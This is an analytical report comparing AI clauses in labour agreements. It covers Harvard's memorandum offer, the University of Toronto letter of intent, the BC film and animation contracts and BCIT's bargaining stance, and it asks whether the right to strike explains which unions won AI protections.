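Because Ontario law leaves AI safeguards mostly to bargaining, a union's best argument for an AI clause is often that another employer has already signed one, though few have. The wording employers have offered or accepted ranges from a promise to discuss problems to rules on pay, liability and consent.

### Harvard's offer to talk

Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) would give the union very little. Harvard could "implement and utilize AI in its sole discretion", and the union could raise concerns at a joint committee. If AI directly affected members' working conditions, the two sides would discuss it. They would also bargain over the effects, but only as far as the National Labor Relations Act, the main American law on private-sector bargaining, already requires. In exchange, the union would withdraw its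 own AI proposal.

The memorandum appears to be an offer rather than a signed agreement, since it names no union and has no signatures. A nearly identical text, Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is labeled "University 8-4-25". Harvard University's *Harvard Graduate Students Union (HGSU-UAW)*, a bargaining page for one of its unions, describes the contract documents posted there as the university's latest proposals. The two memoranda differ in little besides the committee's name, so Harvard's position on AI hardly changed between August 2025 and June 2026.

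An Ontario union might be better off with no AI clause than with this one, which gives the employer "sole discretion." If a contract doesn't mention AI, the union can still argue under the KVP test that management has used software to impose an unreasonable rule. With this clause in the contract, the employer would answer that the union had agreed to give it that discretion.

### The University of Toronto's letter of intent

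United Steelworkers Local 1998 won more at the University of Toronto in September 2026. The local represents more than 6,100 administrative and technical staff, including academic advisors, program coordinators, IT workers and lab assistants.

The dispute began over unfilled posts. *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) reports that the university planned to save $20 million in the next year's budget by not replacing employees who left. If each unfilled post saved $100,000 in pay and benefits, that would mean 200 fewer jobs, though the actual average may be quite different and some of the posts may be outside the local's bargaining unit. Because nobody would be laid off, the usual layoff protections would not apply.

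John Ankenman, the local's president, said members were concerned about job security and workload, according to The Canadian Press (2026). These concerns are linked when an employer leaves posts empty, because the remaining staff have to do the extra work or find a way to reduce it, such as using AI. For example, a department that loses one of its three program coordinators might use a chatbot to answer students' routine questions and never advertise the job. Wexler reports that AI became more central to the talks over the summer.

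After three months of bargaining, 96% of the University of Toronto administrative and technical staff who voted backed a strike. Talks had stalled over wages, health benefits, remote work and AI protections, according to CP24's *Tentative agreement reached with U of T workers* (2026). Staff could strike from Tuesday, September 8, which was also the first day of classes, according to Marchesan's *6,000-plus U of T admin and technical staff in legal strike position* (2026). The two sides reached a tentative agreement that day. The union extended its strike deadline only long enough for members to vote on the deal, CTV News' *Tentative agreement reached with U of T workers* reported. Members have since ratified the contract, which runs to June 30, 2029.

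The contract includes more job protections and a letter of intent on AI, which Wexler describes as among the first of its kind in Canada. The letter covers four subjects:

- protecting employees' data
- using human judgement to review employment decisions
- making AI training available to employees
- monitoring how AI affects administrative work

Feyisama Adara, a member of the union's bargaining team, called the language a "huge win" and "the first point on the board". Adara expects the subject to come up again.

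How much of this the union can enforce depends first on whether the letter is part of the collective agreement. Ontario arbitrators can generally enforce a letter if it is, but some letters state that they are not part of the agreement or that nobody may file a grievance over them. Wexler writes that the university allowed this language into the agreement, which would favour the union if the letter contains no such exclusion.

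The verbs matter next. The table gives hypothetical wording for each subject, not the text of the letter.

| Subject | Wording that would be hard to enforce | Wording that an arbitrator could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Employee data | The university recognizes the need to protect employees' data | The university will not give employees' data to an AI supplier without the union's consent |
| Human review | Human judgement is important in employment decisions | A manager will review the evidence and give written reasons before any discipline, promotion or layoff |
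| Training | The university will encourage employees to learn about AI | Each employee may take ten hours of paid AI training a year |
| Effects on work | The parties will monitor developments | The university will report to the union every six months on work that AI has taken over |

According to Wexler, the language would "recognize a need" for all four measures. If the letter only does that, it is closer to the weaker wording in the table, and an arbitrator would have little to enforce. A firm promise of human review would be more useful. Under such a promise, if the university rejected an employee's application for promotion because of a software ranking that no person had checked, an arbitrator could tell it to decide again. But if a manager had glanced at the ranking and approved it, the union would face the same difficulty as under CUPE's model clause on automated decisions.

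None of the four subjects would oblige the university to fill a post. Monitoring could still be useful, but much less so if the university kept the results from the union. For example, if the results showed that a department had lost five of its 40 administrative staff by 2028 and that AI was handling a third of its student inquiries, the local could use them as evidence in its next round of bargaining.

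The letter may also help the four CUPE locals at the same university, which had received no response to their AI proposal by early December. Earlier in the year, the university told its postdoctoral researchers that it had "no master plan" for AI. It has now accepted that AI's effects on administrative staff need watching, so it would find it somewhat hard to justify ignoring the effects on library staff.

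### Film and television in British Columbia

The most detailed Canadian wording on AI is in a contract for film crews. The British Columbia and Yukon Council of Film Unions (BCCFU) bargains for two unions and IATSE Local 891, the film and theatre workers' local that Crystal Braunwarth represents. BCCFU's *General Memorandum of Agreement of April 1, 2025* (2025) contains a full article on AI and sets the terms of a contract that runs to March 31, 2028.

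The article defines an AI system as any machine-based system that uses AI "as a core function". It also defines the narrower terms machine learning, deep learning and generative AI (which produces new text, images, video or code). These definitions cover any technology that fits them, whatever it is called. Employers can still use older digital tools, such as ordinary visual effects, on the same terms as before.

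Employers keep the right to use AI, including for creative work, and may require employees to use it. For example, a producer can tell an illustrator to use an image generator. She can ask to discuss the decision, and the producer must do so if the schedule allows. She remains under the union contract while she writes prompts, so the producer cannot treat the work as a non-union job. If a generated design copies another artist's work and that artist sues her, the producer must pay for her defence and any liability, unless she broke company policy, failed to disclose her use of AI or was grossly negligent.

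If the producer then lets the other three illustrators go, the union could rely on a sentence that bars an employer from requiring employees to provide prompts "in a manner that results in the displacement of any covered Employee". The producer might reply that the cuts had another cause, or that an outside company wrote the prompts. Because the sentence is awkwardly drafted, an employer could also argue that it only bars a producer from collecting an employee's prompts and reusing them to replace people.

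If the union won, an arbitrator could award the three illustrators lost pay but could not order the producer to stop using the image generator. The article allows every remedy except an injunction and gives arbitrators "no authority to prohibit or restrict" the use of an AI system. This contract would not allow CUPE's proposal to switch off a system suspected of bias until an arbitrator rules.

The unions get information mainly through meetings. Twice a year, a senior executive from each company that develops or uses AI in production must meet the council to discuss current and intended uses. The council can also ask for separate meetings with each company, attended by up to eight union representatives, who must sign confidentiality agreements. These agreements address an objection that Kaiser's managers raised about sharing suppliers' information, but they could also make it harder for a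 union to warn its members.

Phan Nay reports that employers must consult the union before they deploy an AI tool. The contract's AI article is narrower, requiring consultation only with the employee who must use the tool, and only on request. A side letter adds that employers must negotiate over the impact of AI if a union asks, as far as the law requires, and that the contract's older article on technological change still applies. The side letter exempts temporary tests of whether a system works, so a pilot like the imaginary hospital's trial with ten physiotherapists might also be exempt here.

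Only one part of the article gives employees a veto. A producer cannot scan an employee's face or voice for use in a film without clear written consent, and may not make that consent a condition of employment. The producer must describe the intended use and send the union a copy of the consent form before showing it to employees. This veto is much stronger than a right to notice, but it is also easier to grant because a film can usually be made without scanning a particular employee.

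Vancouver animators have won rules that could be more useful to office staff. IATSE Local 938's contracts with two studios, Titmouse and WildBrain, cover more than 500 animators in total. *Why BC Animators Are Breathing Easier about AI* (Phan Nay, 2025) reports that both studios must consult the union before introducing AI tools. They cannot credit work to AI, and the first animator who revises AI-generated material receives full credit for it. Emily Gossmann, a senior steward in the local, says this stops studios from downgrading animators to the lower-paid job of correcting someone else's drawings.

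A hospital transcriptionist who corrects AI drafts faces the same risk of a lower classification. An Ontario local could adapt the animators' rule to say that an employee who checks and completes an AI draft keeps the classification and pay of one who produces the whole document. That would be clearer than leaving an arbitrator to decide whether correcting takes less skill than typing, though the hospital might still need fewer people.

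Performers rely more on consent. Under the British Columbia performers' contract, a producer who wants a digital replica of an actor for a production in which the actor has no role must first get consent and negotiate terms, according to *Understanding AI*, a guide from the performers' union, UBCP/ACTRA. The 2026–27 standard agreement of IATSE Local 849 (2026), which covers film crews in Nova Scotia, New Brunswick and Prince Edward Island, includes a one-page schedule on AI.

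### Is it too early to bargain?

Unions in British Columbia have met more resistance outside film. The BC Federation of Labour represents unions with 500,000 members, and Braunwarth says employers are "just flat out refusing to bargain AI language". Most of these accounts come from unions, but one employer has publicly explained its reasons.

The British Columbia Institute of Technology (BCIT) began negotiations with its Faculty and Staff Association, which has about 1,800 members, in October 2025. The association proposed adding AI to the existing article on technological change, along with principles to prevent harm to employees. It also proposed a joint committee on AI, and asked BCIT to disclose any AI tools that track employees and to have a person review hiring or disciplinary decisions made by AI.

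Chris Hudson, BCIT's vice-president of people, culture and inclusion, told Phan Nay that the pace of change made it "impractical for employers and unions to agree on what the language should be", but that things might be different in "three or four or five years". He said BCIT already had an AI council, made up of different levels of its leadership, to oversee ethical use. Colin Jones, the association's president, was not persuaded, but AI was not a top priority and the association dropped all three proposals to get a settlement. Members ratified the contract in May 2026.

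The film contract shows that negotiators can already write workable AI language. Its definitions describe what a system does, so they can still apply to new products. They come partly from contracts that other IATSE locals signed in 2023, and Braunwarth says the language "holds up" despite the changes since, though it "definitely needs a revamp". An ordinary contract lasts about three years, so a clause that needs revising after that time has lasted long enough.

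The definitions describe AI as improving "as it analyzes more data", so they would probably not cover a scheduling program that follows fixed rules, even if it changed a nurse's shifts every week. A hospital local that copied the film wording would therefore need a separate clause on scheduling and monitoring software. CUPE's broader phrase, "any digital system", would cover the program but would also require many more notices.

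The same film agreement also uses an expiry date to deal with fast-changing technology. Its side letter on productions made for streaming services acknowledges that the business is still experimenting, and it expires at the end of the contract unless both sides renew it. They must meet at least 60 days before then to negotiate new terms based on current conditions. Versions of this side letter go back to at least the 2015–2018 agreement. Employers that worry about being stuck with bad AI wording could ask for a similar expiry date. The union would risk losing its protection just as the technology became more capable, but it would have some protection until then.

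BCIT's objection is also weaker against some of the association's proposals than others. However quickly software improves, an employer can know today whether it uses software to track its staff, and it can follow a rule that a person must review a dismissal. Adding "artificial intelligence" to an existing article on technological change requires no forecast, although the Ontario hospital board considered similar wording unnecessary.

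A committee is even harder to reject as premature, because it gives both sides a way to keep up with changes in AI. British Columbia's teachers asked for one in their last round of bargaining. Lena Palermo, who represents the BC Teachers' Federation on the labour federation's AI committee, told Phan Nay that the employer "was not even willing to discuss it". The speed of AI would not be a good reason to refuse, though the employer may have had others, such as the cost of releasing teachers for meetings.

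The argument is more convincing when a union asks for a lasting limit whose cost nobody can estimate. A hospital that promised never to reduce its clerical staff would be guessing how much work it will have in several years. The nurses' dispute over reporting time shows how long a clause can last. The film employers avoided that kind of promise. They accepted definitions, meetings, training and liability for mistakes, but kept control over which systems to use. Their contract is good evidence that parties can agree early on procedures and narrow protections, but much weaker evidence that they can agree early on how many jobs to keep.

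Waiting has a disadvantage for employees too. If BCIT and its staff return to the subject in four years, BCIT will have chosen many of its AI systems by then. The association would have to seek changes to systems already in use, which is usually harder than influencing a purchase.

Unions have asked the British Columbia government to take this choice away from employers. A three-person panel that reviewed the province's labour code recommended giving unions more power to require consultation over AI tools. Ten months later, the government was still considering its response, according to *Is BC Doing Enough to Protect Workers from AI?* (Phan Nay, 2025).

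### The terms compared

The table compares Harvard's offer with three sets of terms that employers have accepted. The entries for the Toronto letter and the animators' contracts are based on press descriptions.

| | Harvard's offer | University of Toronto letter | BC film crews | Vancouver animators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | None | Not among the four reported subjects | Four related terms | Not among the reported terms |
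| Notice or consultation | Discussion if AI directly affects working conditions | Monitoring of effects on administrative work | Talks with the employee on request, if time allows; twice-yearly meetings with unions | Consultation with the union before new tools |
| Limits on use | None | A recognized need for human review of employment decisions | No face or voice scans without consent | No credit for AI |
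| Job protection | Bargaining over effects where the law requires it | AI training, plus separate job protections in the contract | Training; a limit on prompts that displace employees | Full credit for the first animator to revise AI material |
| Enforcement | Little beyond existing law | Depends on the letter's wording | Arbitration, but no order to stop using AI | Ordinary grievance arbitration |

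None of the four contracts gives a union a fixed period of notice before every new AI system. Such notice was the central demand in OPSEU's hospital proposal, although the press reports don't show that OPSEU specified a number of days. The four contracts are therefore more useful to a union that wants human review, training or protection from liability than to one that wants advance notice.

### How much the right to strike explains

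The right to strike appears to explain much of why some workers have won AI protections and others have not. Hospital staff, who cannot strike, lost their AI proposal. The University of Toronto settled on the day its staff could have walked out. After Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023, the studios agreed not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts, and to seek consent and pay for digital replicas. Canadian screenwriters came close to striking too. Jason Filiatrault of the Writers Guild of Canada credited union efforts for restrictions on AI and recalled an "overwhelming supportive strike vote", according to BIV's *BC film industry divided on future use of AI*.

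But many unions that can strike have won little or nothing on AI. By October, CUPE 3903 at York University had, by its own account, been offered only a committee. Teachers in British Columbia could not get employers to discuss one. At BCIT, the association decided that AI was not worth delaying a settlement for.

At Harvard, even long strikes had not produced contracts. The graduate students' union, which represents more than 4,000 student workers, struck for 40 days in the spring of 2026 and walked out again on October 27. Its three main demands, none of them about AI, were better pay and benefits, protections for noncitizen workers and an independent process for harassment complaints, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Graduate Student Union to Strike for Second Time This Year* (2026). Another union, of about 2,600 lecturers, researchers and other academic staff, ended a weeklong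 strike in November without a contract. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Academic Workers End Strike Without a Contract* (2026) reported that the university had doubled its proposed raise from 3.5% to 7% but would not move on other key issues. A strike can therefore raise an employer's pay offer without changing its position on other issues, and a union seems unlikely to win AI terms by striking unless they are among its main demands.

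During the 2025 strike by OPSEU's college support staff, the colleges' bargaining council said it had improved its offer on technological change. Better terms of this kind could protect employees when a college introduces AI, even if they don't mention AI. But the council was publicly defending its position in the dispute, and it was describing an offer that was not part of a contract.

Film employers also had their own reasons to accept limits on AI. Gossmann told Phan Nay that studios were hesitant to adopt AI while courts decided whether it violated copyright, and that they did not want their own films used as training data. The BCCFU agreement reflects the same concern by letting an employer reject any AI output that could weaken its copyright. A hospital buying a scanner has no comparable copyright worry, but it does have to protect patients' privacy, so a union might get further with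 a clause on recordings and data than with one on staffing.

The film unions had another advantage. The employers' side in British Columbia included Canadian affiliates of the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the Hollywood studios. The studios had already signed similar AI terms in the United States, so their affiliates could hardly argue that such terms were impossible. Ontario's hospitals have no such precedent in their own sector.

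There are too few contracts to separate these causes. The cases differ in industry, country, law and date, and unions are more likely to publicize an AI clause they won than one they dropped. The talks at the University of Toronto may offer a somewhat better comparison, because the CUPE locals there face the same employer as the Steelworkers did, in the same year and with the same general right to strike. If they win similar or stronger terms, it will seem less likely that the September letter resulted from one well-timed deadline. If they win nothing, the likely reasons will include the size of the Steelworkers' unit and how much disruption its members could cause in the first week of classes.

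The September letter is useful to hospital unions in a way the film contracts are not, because it comes from a large, publicly funded Ontario employer and the two sides negotiated it under a strike deadline. An arbitration board tries to replicate that kind of bargaining. OPSEU could cite the letter in the next hospital round to support clauses on human review, employee data or training. It would help much less with another proposal on advance notice, because notice was not among the letter's four reported subjects.
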